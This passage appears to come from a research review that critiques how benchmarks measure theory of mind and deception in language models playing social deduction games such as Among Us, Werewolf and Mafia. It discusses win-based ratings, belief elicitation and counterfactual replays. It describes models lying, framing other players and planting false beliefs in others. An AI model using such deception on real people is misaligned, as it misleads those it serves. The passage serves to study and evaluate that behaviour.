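Another way to prevent a model from recognising a familiar story is to make it produce the events. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called NCP-ExploreToM, in which the model must achieve a list of goals by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia has to end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The model can achieve this by bringing Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending her to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to reception. It cannot persuade people by talking to them, so it has to control what each person sees.

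On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Forty human participants, who between them attempted each task once, succeeded 55% of the time. The human and model scores are not strictly comparable, because the participants had already passed two practice tasks and used a drag-and-drop display, while the models worked from text. The participants used the display because people in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text.

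Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions, to compare answering with acting, sometimes called literal and functional theory of mind. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly on 84% of the false-belief tasks but scored only 34% for acting, so testing its answers alone would have greatly overstated its ability to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, but often on different tasks. It achieved the goals in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers did little to predict which beliefs it could bring about.

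The test does not rule out every shortcut. People in its simulated world believe only what they have observed, so a model can plan using the rule that they expect things to be where they last saw them. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that success on the test does not show how the models achieved it. They suspect that the models rely on word associations, partly because the models' scores varied more than those of human participants between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. For GPT-5, this variation is weak evidence of word association. Its success rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across the five settings, compared with 2 for humans, but with only 88 such tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 4.

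### Changing the partner

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game in which a player has to keep separate track of what two other players know. An encoder and a decoder share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane". Each turn, the encoder receives a three-digit code and gives a hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The decoder uses the keywords to work out the code. An interceptor hears the same hints and tries to guess the code without knowing the keywords, so the encoder needs hints that are clear to the decoder but obscure to the interceptor. The code becomes public after each turn, so the interceptor gradually learns what kind of hint goes with each digit.

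Decrypto avoids features such as arithmetic, spatial layouts and long stories, which can make a language model fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. It also allows 8.8 billion keyword combinations, so a model cannot have memorised them all.

Even so, a simple program did better than all the language models in the main comparison. It chose and decoded hints using a table of how similar words are in meaning, with no account of what anyone believed. It did well because the encoder and decoder used the same table. When Lupu and colleagues had it decode the hints that people had given their human partners in ten games against Llama 3.1 70B, it won none of them, while the original human decoders had won four. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models, won about one game in six. The Schelling task could miss a similar shortcut because each model plays with itself and never with an unfamiliar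 partner.

Lupu and colleagues also asked the encoder to predict what the interceptor would guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that the interceptor would get the code right on nearly every turn, although the true rate was about 52%. They predicted this even on the first turn, when the interceptor has no information and a 1-in-24 chance of guessing the code. Stressing in the prompt that the interceptor did not know the keywords made no difference. The models seem to have treated the interceptor as having the same information they had. Most of them date from 2024 and early 2025, so later models may do better.

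In another test, Lupu and colleagues revealed the keywords to a model playing the interceptor and asked what a second interceptor would have guessed before the reveal. Most models' answers took into account that this player would not have known the keywords. A stricter standard counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the model's own guess from before the reveal, and no model met it more than 10% of the time. This standard seems too strict, because the models had no access to their earlier guesses and two interceptors might well guess differently.

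### Matching the behaviour or the computation

Each of these tests blocks some shortcuts, but researchers disagree about whether blocking enough of them could ever establish that a model has theory of mind. Hu and colleagues distinguish *behaviour-matching*, which requires a model to give the same answers as people, from *computation-matching*, which requires it to reach them by the same kind of process. They favour computation-matching as the standard.

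In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. An animal that touches its own forehead appears to recognise itself. But an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising anything. The philosopher Ned Block made a more general version of this argument in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism". He imagined a machine that stores sensible replies for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks them up. It would talk as well as a person, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, good behaviour alone cannot prove that a machine understands anything.

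The process also matters in practice because it determines what a model will do in untested situations. A model playing Ann might reuse accusations that have worked in other games of Mafia. It may do as well as a model that works out what Emil believes when Emil plays in familiar ways, but do worse when he does something unusual.

The strongest argument on the other side is that nobody knows which computation a model should match. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how people understand each other's mental states. People may reason from a theory of how minds cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states more directly from visible cues. People credit one another with theory of mind without settling this question. A different process also need not be worse. For example, a calculator multiplies reliably without using the method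 children learn at school.

Block's machine is also impossible to build, because there are far too many conversations to store. Real models have much less memory than it would need, so fewer shortcuts can pass a test that is more varied and unfamiliar. For some purposes the process hardly matters, since a model that can reliably plant false beliefs in people is dangerous however it does so.

The two sides are closer in practice. Hu and colleagues accept that every evaluation has to measure some kind of behaviour, and they recommend tests that check whether a model has learned a general principle. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a model might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then sees a character who can save effort by going through a hole in a barrier. The model should pass if it has learned that people avoid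 unnecessary effort, but fail if it has only learned about bridges.

Hu and colleagues also warn that making tests trickier to rule out shortcuts can add difficulties unrelated to theory of mind. They recommend control conditions to distinguish these difficulties from failures of theory of mind. With the transparent bag, for instance, a tester could first ask whether Sam can see the popcorn. If the model answers that she can, but still answers that she believes the bag contains chocolate, its mistake is in inferring her belief rather than in recognising that the bag is transparent.

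## What do win rates and rankings measure?

Ann and Dina can win without fooling anyone, but researchers often treat such wins as evidence of skill at deception and rank models by them.

### Ratings built from wins

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, gave every model two ratings, a "Deception Elo" for its games as an impostor and a "Detection Elo" for its games as a crewmate. Elo is the system behind chess ratings. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates' ratings average C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

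E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the impostor's expected chance of winning. If its rating equals the crewmates' average, E is 50% and a win adds 16 points. If the crewmates average 200 points more, E is 24% and a win adds 24 points. The formula ignores what anyone said or believed, so with the same ratings, an impostor that wins by killing quickly and never speaking gains as much as one that wins by talking the crew into voting out an innocent player.

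The researchers ran 2,054 games between 18 models, with five crewmates and two impostors in each game. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were similar to those of smaller models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection. A later study of the same game, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), cites these ratings as evidence that reasoning models are often very good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception.

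The sizes of the two teams may explain part of the gap. When models are assigned to seats at random, a crewmate shares its result with four teammates and an impostor with only one, so an excellent detective has less influence on the result than an excellent impostor. Detection ratings would therefore tend to bunch together even if models differed as much in detecting as in deceiving.

Foaster, which publishes a Werewolf leaderboard, also rates models separately as wolves and as villagers. It interprets the wolf rating as skill at manipulation, but the rating shows which models win more often as wolves, not which are better liars. For example, Grok 4 Fast has a wolf rating of 1242, ahead of Kimi K2 at 1168. Yet Foaster describes Kimi K2 as a showman who makes audacious claims, and Grok 4 Fast as an "opportunistic survivor" that keeps a low profile and waits for the villagers to make mistakes,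 although it can be manipulative late in the game.

### Measuring beliefs as well as wins

Mirakhor's thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tests whether ratings of this kind track deception. Its benchmark, AmongUs-X, records what the players believe as well as who wins.

Players move between 14 rooms and see only the players in the same room as them. Finding a body or pressing an emergency button starts a meeting, which has three rounds of discussion and then a simultaneous vote. The crewmates win by finishing their chores or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win when there are as many of them as crewmates, or when time runs out with chores unfinished, so an impostor can sometimes win just by hiding.

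Twice in each meeting, before anyone speaks and again just before the vote, every player privately gives the probability that each of the others is an impostor. (For models with public weights, Mirakhor also took a token-probability readout.) *Deceptive efficacy* is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor between these two points:

efficacy = average of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

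Suppose three crewmates each give Ann a 0.40 chance of being an impostor before a meeting, and 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 afterwards. Their average falls from 0.40 to 0.35, so her efficacy is +0.05. A negative score means that the crewmates left the meeting more suspicious of her on average.

Mirakhor ran 8,718 games in two forms. In *self-play*, which covered 21 models and 1,920 games, one model controlled every player. In *cross-play*, which covered 20 models and 6,798 games, one model played all the crewmates and another played the impostors, and the two then swapped roles. Both forms used four line-ups, with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors.

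All 21 models had negative average efficacy in self-play, from −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B to −0.005 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The impostors still won 26% of the games. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving, "without ever successfully deceiving anyone" as the score defines deception.

This claim goes too far, because the scores are averages. The DeepSeek model averaged −0.005 over 311 measurements, with a standard deviation of 0.150, so suspicion must have fallen in some of those meetings, and probably in a large share.

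### What the rankings track

In cross-play, Mirakhor rated each model in each role by the logarithm of its odds of winning in that role, then checked whether higher-rated models also scored higher on particular skills. Detection skill is one minus the average squared error of a crewmate's suspicions. "Survival" combines how long an impostor lasted with the share of crewmates it killed.

Mirakhor also tried two more elaborate rating systems. Bradley–Terry finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely, given who played whom. TrueSkill updates an estimate of each player's skill after every game and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. The table gives the correlations across the 20 models, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

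| Rating system | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of winning | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

No system's impostor ratings tracked deceptive efficacy closely. More sophisticated arithmetic cannot solve this, since all three systems use only wins and losses.

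The 0.81 correlation with detection is less reliable than it looks. The cross-play games covered only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of a crewmate model with a different impostor model, so a model's win rate partly depends on which opponents it faced. Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill ratings adjust for opponents, and their correlations with detection are only 0.44 and 0.48. In the simplest system, crewmate ratings also correlated at 0.83 with how concentrated the crewmates' votes were on one player, so voting together may matter as much as voting correctly.

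For impostors, the comparison between deception and survival is weak. Mirakhor gives 95% intervals of −0.10 to 0.42 for the correlation with deception and 0.25 to 0.61 for survival. Those intervals come from resampling meetings among the same 20 models, so they omit the uncertainty from having so few models. The standard formula for a correlation among 20 cases gives wider intervals of −0.25 to 0.60 for deception and 0.03 to 0.76 for survival. It gives 0.57 to 0.92 for detection.

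In the two line-ups with a single impostor, ratings correlated at least as strongly with deceptive efficacy (0.36 and 0.48) as with survival (0.35 and 0.40). Survival dominates only in the two line-ups with a second impostor, although the thesis that reports these figures says it dominates in all four. It is unsurprising that the survival score correlates with winning, because the score counts kills and impostors can win by killing crewmates.

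The thesis describes the relationship between impostor wins and deceptive efficacy in self-play as "essentially flat", but the correlation it reports is 0.65. Models whose impostors aroused less extra suspicion tended to win more often as impostors. This is not good evidence that deception wins games, because impostors in self-play face copies of the same model. If that model is bad at detection, its impostors win more and also attract less suspicion. Holding detection skill constant lowers the correlation to about 0.15.

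### The effect of the rules

In 26 of the 37 pairs of models that played both roles against each other, the crewmates won more often whichever model played them. Mirakhor argues that a single rating per model cannot represent such results. It could if the rating system also included an allowance for the role, just as football ratings can allow for home advantage. The crewmates won about 90% of cross-play games in the smallest line-up, so a model would have to be much better than its opponent to overcome that advantage. The results from the 26 pairs show that the roles are unequal, but the models may still differ in skill.

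Adding a second impostor changed the crewmates' win rate by about as much as the gap between the highest and lowest models. With four crewmates and one impostor, the crewmates won 94% of self-play games on average, but with two impostors they won 46%, a drop of 48 percentage points. Across models, the crewmates' win rate ranged from 40% for Llama-3.2-3B to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one of the Gemma models, a gap of 47 points. Without the Llama model, the gap is 24 points.

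Mirakhor attributes the drop to impostors covering for each other, but the rules provide a simpler explanation. A lone impostor has to get rid of three of the four crewmates to make the numbers equal, while a pair has to get rid of only two. The pair can also kill twice as fast, and the crewmates have to eject both. A model could therefore look like a far better impostor on one leaderboard than on another only because the first uses larger teams of impostors.

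### Does a negative score mean that the lies failed?

The simulator writes much of the deception in AmongUs-X. In earlier versions of the game, impostors often confessed to killings or could not give a usable alibi. To prevent this, the simulator gives an impostor a false location after each kill and offers three kinds of lie at each meeting: a safe alibi, a story that frames a crewmate, and a false sighting of the victim alive. The model chooses one and decides how to defend it. A filter also rejects statements in which the impostor gives itself away, and makes the model try again. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. The benchmark therefore tests how well a model delivers a lie more than whether it would think of one.

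The simulator also helps the listeners by checking claims about location against its records, and it can insert the words "LIE DETECTED" into a listener's prompt. If it checks against everything that happened, and not only what that listener saw, it exposes the false alibis it supplied. Suspicion would then rise however well the impostor argued.

Even without these warnings, suspicion of a real impostor should usually rise during a meeting, because the crewmates share what they have seen. Suppose that Ben gives Ann a 40% chance of being an impostor. A certain clue has a 75% chance of coming up in the discussion if she is guilty, and a 50% chance if she is innocent. A rational Ben will suspect her at 50% if the clue comes up and at 25% if it does not. If she is guilty, his suspicion will therefore average

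0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 25% ≈ 44%.

Her expected efficacy is about −0.04, and no clue can make the expected value positive if the listener is rational. If p is a rational listener's suspicion before the discussion and q is their suspicion afterwards, then the average of q when the player is guilty equals the overall average of q², divided by p, which is never less than p. An impostor facing perfectly rational crewmates can therefore average at most zero, and only if the discussion gives them no information about who is guilty. Language models do not reason perfectly, so positive scores are possible, but even a very good liar can score slightly below zero.

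In the thesis's self-play games, the openly available models with 26 to 70 billion parameters detected impostors better than those with 3 to 4 billion, but their average deceptive efficacy was lower (−0.099 compared with −0.050). Mirakhor summarises this as "Capacity buys detection, not deception", the reverse of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded from wins. But the larger models' impostors were lying to larger models, which got more out of the discussion, so their lower scores may not mean they were worse at deceiving. The cross-play games avoid this problem by pitting different models against each other. Deceptive efficacy did not rise with size there either, but the models did not all face the same opponents.

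Comparing suspicion before and after a meeting also leaves out what would have happened without the lie. Suppose Fay saw Ann near the body. If Ann says nothing, Fay's testimony will raise the crewmates' average suspicion of Ann from 0.20 to 0.60. If Ann invents an alibi, suspicion rises only to 0.35. Her efficacy is then 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15, although the lie kept suspicion 0.25 lower than it would have been. Ann can also get a positive score without saying anything, because suspicion of her may fall if Fay mistakenly accuses Carl and everyone believes it.

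An impostor can also survive a vote while becoming more suspected, as long as someone else is suspected even more. If suspicion of Ann, the impostor, rises from 0.20 to 0.35 while her false story raises suspicion of Carl from 0.20 to 0.60, the crewmates will probably eject Carl.

The benchmark's social influence score has a similar weakness. It measures how much the other players' voting intentions change during a meeting, regardless of who caused the change. Models with high social influence as impostors tended to have low deceptive efficacy, which Mirakhor interprets as a sign that they are persuasive in general but not in their own defence. But an impostor would also get a high influence score if the whole crew came to suspect it during the meeting, even if it had persuaded no one.

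### The missing experiment

An experimenter could measure the effect of a lie by saving the game just before Ann speaks and continuing it from many identical copies. In some copies she gives her alibi, and in others she says nothing. The other players carry on as usual, and the experimenter compares their suspicion of her before the vote. In the example, average suspicion would be 0.35 with the alibi and 0.60 without it, so the lie would have lowered suspicion by 0.25. Playing each copy to the end would also show whether the lie made Ann's side more likely to win.

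Each version would have to be run many times, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the conversations would soon diverge. Silence might look suspicious, so in some runs Ann should make a bland remark instead. The simulator's lie warnings would have to be turned off. Like private questioning, this test is impossible with human players but straightforward with programs.

Some researchers already measure the effect of smaller parts of a conversation. Foaster can record voting intentions before and after each message, and *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures shifts in belief in Werewolf. Measuring beliefs just before and after one statement makes it less likely that other players' evidence caused the change. But this still compares players' beliefs with what they believed before the statement, not with what they would have believed if the speaker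 had kept quiet.

Adding a section on beliefs to a player's prompt may change game results because of the beliefs or merely because the prompt has an extra section. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) proposes separating these effects by keeping the section's format but shuffling its contents. If the results change just as much with shuffled beliefs, the information in them was not the cause.

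### Comparing models with expert players

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, compare models with skilled human players. They object that a bad player can win with strong teammates, and that a werewolf can survive by echoing the villagers while contributing little. They use material from more than 80 games on *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show.

A model receives the public information that the winning side's most valuable player had at a decisive moment in a game, and chooses among nine actions. The correct answer paraphrases what that player did. In one question, the player is a werewolf posing as the Guard. The correct answer is to hint that a fellow werewolf should expose himself and to point out whom to kill. Exposing himself ends the day and lets the werewolves kill again.

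Two further tests measure votes and beliefs separately. One compares the player a model says it would vote out with the expert's vote, and the other compares the players it names as opponents with its actual opponents. A werewolf often does best by voting for someone it knows to be innocent. The usual measure of vote accuracy would count this as a mistake, but the voting test counts it as correct if the expert voted the same way.

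Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the expert's course of action 72% of the time, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 61%. Eight of the fifteen models scored below 50%. Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's 32% as close to random, but guessing among nine options would give only 11%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched the expert's vote most often, at 78%, and GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents, at 62%.

Every model faces the same positions in this test, so its score does not depend on its teammates or opponents. But the test still depends partly on who won the original games, because the answers marked correct come only from winning players. A good plan that failed through bad luck can never be the right answer, and a model that finds a better move than the expert's gets no credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to write the questions and the wrong answers, which may have contributed to its lead. Choosing a lie from a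 list is also easier than inventing one and defending it against people who answer back.

Song and colleagues also ran a small controlled comparison, which AmongUs-X lacks. To test whether persuasive language had misled the models, they rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries, leaving the evidence and the correct answers unchanged. Scores on the voting and opponent tests rose by about 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, changed by less than 2% for three other models, and fell by 4% for GPT-5-nano. Persuasive wording therefore seems to have misled some models slightly. The effect of the lies themselves is unknown, because the summaries still contained the false claims.

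## How are a player's private beliefs elicited, and what do they reveal?

Suppose Ben comes to believe that Carl is Mafia, and says so. He and Ann have then made the same false statement, but only Ann is lying. To tell a lie from a mistake, a researcher has to know what each speaker believed at the time, and the simplest way to find out is to ask each of them in private.

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) used an early version of this method. Four players each describe a secret word without saying it. Three of them have the same word and the fourth, the spy, has a similar one, such as "GPT" instead of "BERT". No player, including the spy, knows who the spy is. After the first round of descriptions, the researchers asked the model playing the spy to guess everyone's word and identity, and then to predict what the other players would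 guess about it. The rules of the game don't determine what players believe, so the researchers scored the second answer against the other players' own guesses.

GPT-4 correctly predicted what identity the other players would assign it 67% of the time. The first-order answers, about who the players actually were, were no better than guesses. The four models tested recognised that they were the spy in 14% to 23% of games, while picking one of the four players at random would be right 25% of the time. They scored 72% to 77% on the other players' identities. If that score is the share of the three others labelled correctly, a random pick would get 75%, because most players are not the spy.

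### Asking without interrupting the game

After each public message, MafiaScope's game engine asks each living player about their private beliefs in a copy of that player's conversation, so the questions and answers don't affect the game. It saves the answers in a separate log, each with the round, message number and player's name.

In the example game, the engine might pause after Dina backs Ann's accusation and prompt Ben's copy for each other player's role, his confidence from 0 to 100, and his reasons. The copy might answer that Ann is Mafia (confidence 65) because she gave no reason for accusing Carl, and that Dina is Mafia (confidence 55) because she agreed at once. It might list the others as "Unknown". The engine stores the true roles, so it can mark both guesses correct without human help.

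The player also answers questions about how suspicious each of the others is, ranking them in order, what the player plans to do next, and what attitude each person has towards the player. The attitude question elicits second-order beliefs. If Ben's copy answers that Fay suspects him, the engine looks up what Fay's copy reported about Ben at the same point in the game.

The answers never enter the game, but the engine can insert a player's previous assessment of the roles into the next question. Karpov warns that this may anchor players to earlier guesses and make them more committed whatever the evidence. The questions also added 631 calls to the model per game, on top of the 27 needed to play. In an earlier batch of games, a limit of 400 tokens (word fragments) per answer cut off 73% of the answers about roles, and a repair program had to salvage the complete parts.

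### What the villagers reported

Karpov reports a batch of 32 games between copies of DeepSeek's chat model. Each game had two Mafia members, a Doctor and four villagers, and the Mafia won 31 of the 32. The table shows the villagers' and Doctors' answers about other players' roles. Recall is the share of their judgements about Mafia members that were correct, with "Unknown" counted as a miss.

| | Opening round | Round one | Round two |
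|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "Unknown" | 74.9% | 23.1% | 0.6% |
| Recall of Mafia members | 5.4% | 26.6% | 60.9% |
| Recall expected by chance | 33.3% | 39.5% | 39.4% |

Recall reached 93.5% in round three, but few games lasted that long, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 100%.

Much of the rise up to round two comes from players becoming willing to name a role at all. If they answered "Unknown" equally often about Mafia members and everyone else, then when they did name a role, they correctly identified about 22% of Mafia members in the opening round, 35% in round one and 61% in round two. Only the round-two figure beats chance. By round one, the villagers had mostly stopped answering "Unknown" but had not yet learned anything useful about who was in the Mafia.

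Even the round-two figure of 60.9% may overstate how well players judge one another, because eliminations reveal roles and leave fewer suspects, and games that last that long are not typical. The figure rests on 304 judgements, compared with 2,539 in round one, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 75%. About a third of all the private questions in the 32 games produced no usable answer, although the ten games with almost no missing answers gave similar results.

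In the logs, a player's top suspect also changed between consecutive rankings 49% of the time, not counting changes forced by a death. About half of those changes went back to somebody the player had suspected before and then dropped. A record of votes would miss these shifts because it contains only one name per player per day. Some of the shifts may be random variation in the answers rather than changes of mind.

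### Imagined suspicion

The players expected more suspicion than they faced. In the 32 games, they predicted suspicion from another player 1.53 times as often as that player reported it. The gap appeared in both the English and Russian games.

Karpov compares this with the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice them. An early wording of the question told players that "if you suspect someone, they may sense it", which might have suggested the idea, but removing the sentence made little difference. The ratio was 1.58 in five games with the sentence and 1.48 in five without it.

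In the 32 games, Mafia members predicted that others would suspect them at 1.08 times the actual rate, while innocent players predicted 1.84 times the actual rate. The make-up of the teams could explain much of this difference. A Mafia member knows who is innocent, so she never truly suspects an innocent player, even when she accuses him. If he takes her accusation at face value, he predicts suspicion where there is none. Two of an innocent player's six opponents are Mafia, so if he expects equal suspicion from all six, he will overestimate the total by half, even if he is exactly right about the other four. Mafia members cannot make this mistake, because the scoring leaves out pairs of Mafia partners and all their other opponents are villagers who might really suspect them. On this explanation, the innocent players' error comes from failing to see through false accusations and has little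 to do with self-consciousness.

The ratio also depends on a scoring rule. A player's prediction that "Fay suspects me" is scored against Fay's answer to a different question, about roles. For the 1.53 figure, Fay counts as suspicious if she names the player as Mafia with a confidence of at least 50. With a threshold of 30 the ratio is 1.32, and with 70 it is 3.05.

Whether the players showed any second-order skill depends even more on the threshold. At 50, their predictions matched the other player's reported attitude (suspicious, trusting or neutral) 54.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for always guessing the most common attitude. The two were nearly equal at 30, and at 70 the players did worse than the fixed guess (70.3% compared with 78.1%). These games are therefore good evidence that the model overpredicts suspicion, but they give little evidence that it can identify who suspects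 it.

### The vote against Gray

In one game, a villager called Gray was voted out five to one. One Mafia member had turned the discussion towards Gray, the other joined in, and a villager then endorsed the accusation. In the private rankings taken during the vote, Gray averaged 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the most suspicious player. The villagers who voted against Gray were therefore voting in line with their private rankings, rather than going against them to follow the crowd.

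The same figure also shows a problem with the question. Five other players were alive, two of them Mafia. If the 0.96 average includes all five rankings, the Mafia members must also have put Gray at or near the top, although they knew that Gray was innocent. "Who is suspicious?" can mean "Who do I think is guilty?" or "Who looks guilty?", and a player who is trying to get Gray eliminated may answer the second. A question about Gray's role is less ambiguous.

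MafiaScope can also save a game and continue it from any point, which allows something close to the experiment that AmongUs-X lacks. Karpov took the three messages that led to Gray's elimination. For each one, the engine continued the game five times from just before the message, so that the speaker wrote a new one, and five times from just after it, keeping the original. Gray was eliminated in two of five continuations when the second Mafia member wrote a new message, and in four of five when the original was kept. The difference was smaller for the first Mafia member's message and absent for the villager's.

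Five continuations are far too few to show that the second message mattered. If the message had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about half the time. A researcher would need roughly 25 continuations on each side to reliably detect a true rise from 40% to 80%. The comparison is also with whatever else the speaker might have said, which could easily be another accusation of Gray, so it does not show what would have happened if the speaker had kept quiet.

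### Reading a belief from "Yes" and "No"

MafiaScope's players state their confidence in words and numbers. For models whose inner workings are public, AmongUs-X also uses a *token-probability readout*, a belief estimate taken from the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. (A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one.)

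Mirakhor puts a question such as "Is Ann the Impostor?" to a copy of a player's conversation, once for each of the other living players. The readout is

belief = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P(Yes) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes", "yes" and "Y", and P(No) does the same for "No".

Suppose the model playing Ben gives "Yes" a probability of 0.24 and "yes" 0.06, for a total of 0.30. It gives "No" 0.42 and "no" 0.08, for a total of 0.50. The remaining 0.20 is spread over other words, such as "Based" or "I". The readout is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375, so Ben's estimated belief that Ann is an impostor is 37.5%.

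The division discards how much probability went to other words. If the model had given "Yes" 0.003 and "No" 0.005, the readout would still be 0.375, though the model would almost never have answered with either word. The question's wording is also awkward in games with two impostors, since "the Impostor" suggests there is only one.

For crewmates, the two methods usually agreed on who was most suspicious, but the stated probabilities tended towards 0 or 1, while the readouts fell more often between 0.2 and 0.5. Mirakhor's explanation is that training a language model to be a chatbot makes its written answers more clear-cut than the probabilities behind them.

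An impostor may also give different answers because the model is staying in character. When the model playing Ann is asked privately for the chance that her partner Dina is an impostor, it may write "5%", as an innocent player might. If it is asked for one word, it may still be more likely to say "No", but give "Yes" a probability of 0.3. The readout records that 0.3 whichever word the model would have said. Mirakhor therefore considers the readout closer to what the model believes.

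But the readout is still based on what the model would say. If the model is fully committed to playing an innocent Ann, nearly all the probability will go to "No", and the readout will match the lie. Mirakhor compared the two methods only for crewmates, so it is unknown how often they diverge for impostors.

Mirakhor could use the readout only for the 11 open models in AmongUs-X, because the companies behind the ten closed ones did not supply the probabilities. Two of the open models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. Mirakhor turned this off for the Yes-or-No question so that the first word would be the answer. As a result, the readout may miss conclusions that these models reach only by reasoning at length.

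### How an accusation changes beliefs

Private questions do not have to go to the model that played the game. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* put them to models that read other models' games, so that every model judged the same evidence. The researchers collected 200 seven-player games of Werewolf and marked 1,224 messages in which one player either voiced suspicion of another or directly accused them of being a wolf. They then tested 40 configurations of open models with between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters. (Some models counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.)

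Each model read the game up to one of these messages from the viewpoint of a surviving player on the village's side. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then saw the message and its own earlier ratings, and reported how much each belief had changed, again from −3 to +3.

Before the message, the models already rated true wolves as more wolf-like than true villagers, by 0.80 points for models of up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion. After a direct accusation by a villager, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.98 on average and suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.51. When a wolf made the accusation, suspicion of the accused rose by 0.74 and suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.34. Voicing a suspicion changed beliefs about the accused less than a direct accusation did. Accusing Carl would therefore make him look worse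 and Ann look better.

The effect on the accused was strongest when the model trusted the accuser, and it was then almost the same whether the accuser was a villager (0.94) or a wolf (0.96). The researchers take this to mean that models accept what trusted players say without allowing for deception. However, a reader of the game cannot see the accuser's role, so even a perfect reasoner might respond in the same way to a villager and to a wolf who has earned trust. The models' mistake, if they made one, would be to trust too easily or to follow trusted players more than they deserve. Judging that would require knowing how often trusted accusers were right.

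The responses to distrusted accusers are easier to interpret. When a wolf the model already suspected accused another player, the smallest models still became more suspicious of the accused, by 0.30, and less suspicious of the wolf, by 0.56. Models with at least 30 billion parameters instead treated the accusation as a reason to doubt the wolf, becoming more suspicious of the wolf, by 0.47, and slightly less suspicious of the accused, by 0.12.

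In a preliminary test, six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, went further in the same direction. After a wolf's direct accusation, their suspicion of the accused fell by 0.13 on average and their suspicion of the wolf rose by 0.50. But when they trusted the wolf, their suspicion of the accused rose by 0.81. It is therefore mainly the smaller and older models that readily believe accusations, though the closed models also believe a liar they already trust.

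The researchers showed each model its earlier ratings so that it would concentrate on the new message, but they acknowledge that this may have anchored its answer. Asking how far a belief has moved may also suggest that it should have moved, though "no change" was the most common answer in every size group. Asking for a fresh rating after the message would avoid both problems, but the model might then also reconsider everything before the message.

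### Speakers who label their own lies

A belief report can expose a lie indirectly, when it contradicts what the player said in public. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) asked players about lying directly. Their version of Werewolf has eight players in the usual roles: four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After every statement, the speaker says privately whether it was deceptive and, if so, which of four types of deception it was: leaving something out, distorting a fact, diverting attention or making something up. The other players privately judge whether the statement was deceptive and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

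This can distinguish Ann's lie about Carl from Ben's mistake, and it can catch a misleading silence that no comparison with the facts would reveal. But WOLF does not keep the answers out of the game as MafiaScope does. Each new suspicion score updates a running total that can affect the player's later decisions:

new total = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old total.

If Ben's total for Ann is 0.4 and he scores her next statement at 0.9, the total rises to 0.75, so a single suspicious remark can outweigh everything before it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that players may speak differently because they have to label their own statements.

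WOLF reports that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, across 100 games with 7,320 statements in total, but its detailed results do not match this figure. A breakdown by role covers only 324 statements, and the werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 (76%) as deceptive. A breakdown by type of deception covers 710 statements, of which 40% were labelled deceptive. These figures cannot all describe the same data, so WOLF does not establish how often werewolves lie.

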